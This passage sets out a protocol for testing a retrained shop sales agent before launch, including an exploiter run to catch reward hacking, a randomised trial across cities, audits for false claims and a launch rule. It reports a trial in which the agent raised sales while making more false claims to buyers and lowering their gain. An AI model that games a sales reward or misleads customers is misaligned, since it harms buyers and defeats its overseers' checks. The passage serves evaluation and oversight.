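3. *Run an exploiter.* In a simulated shop, a program that uses every known trick must earn less reward than the current agent. If it earns more, the shop fixes the reward before training.
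4. *Randomise the cities.* Twenty cities get the new agent for three months and twenty keep the old one.
5. *Collect the checks.* The shop audits 10,100 conversations in each group, which is enough to detect a rise in false claims to 1.43%. It also places 300 test orders in each group and asks 5,000 buyers in each to choose again. If buyers' gains have a standard deviation of $5 and cities differ little, this measures the difference between the groups to within about $10 per 1,000 visitors.
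6. *Apply the rule.* A statistically significant rise in false claims, or more than one bad test order, prevents the launch. Otherwise the decision depends on how much buyers gain.

Suppose the new agent makes 44 sales per 1,000 visitors. If each sale were still worth $5 to the buyer, buyers would gain an extra $20 per 1,000 visitors. The shop's rule compares the measured change with this prediction:

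| Change in buyers' gain per 1,000 visitors | Decision |
|---|---|
| $15 or more | Launch the agent and keep rewarding sales |
| $10 to $15 | Launch it, refit the relation and reward sales less in the next round of training |
| Less than $10 | Keep the old agent and stop rewarding sales |

In the trial, false claims rise to 1.4% and buyers' average gain per sale falls to $4.20. Although sales rise by 10%, buyers' total gain falls by $15 to about $185 per 1,000 visitors, so the shop keeps the old agent.

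The shop might then train another version on purchases that customers kept through a 60-day period of easy returns. That version needs a new trial with new test accounts and new buyers, because the first results influenced its design. If it passes, the shop launches it in 30 cities and keeps the old agent in 10 others for a year. The shop repeats the audits every three months, and at the end of the year it asks customers in both groups of cities whether they still use what they bought. The protocol covers only buyers, so the shop would have to measure any harm to suppliers or the public separately.
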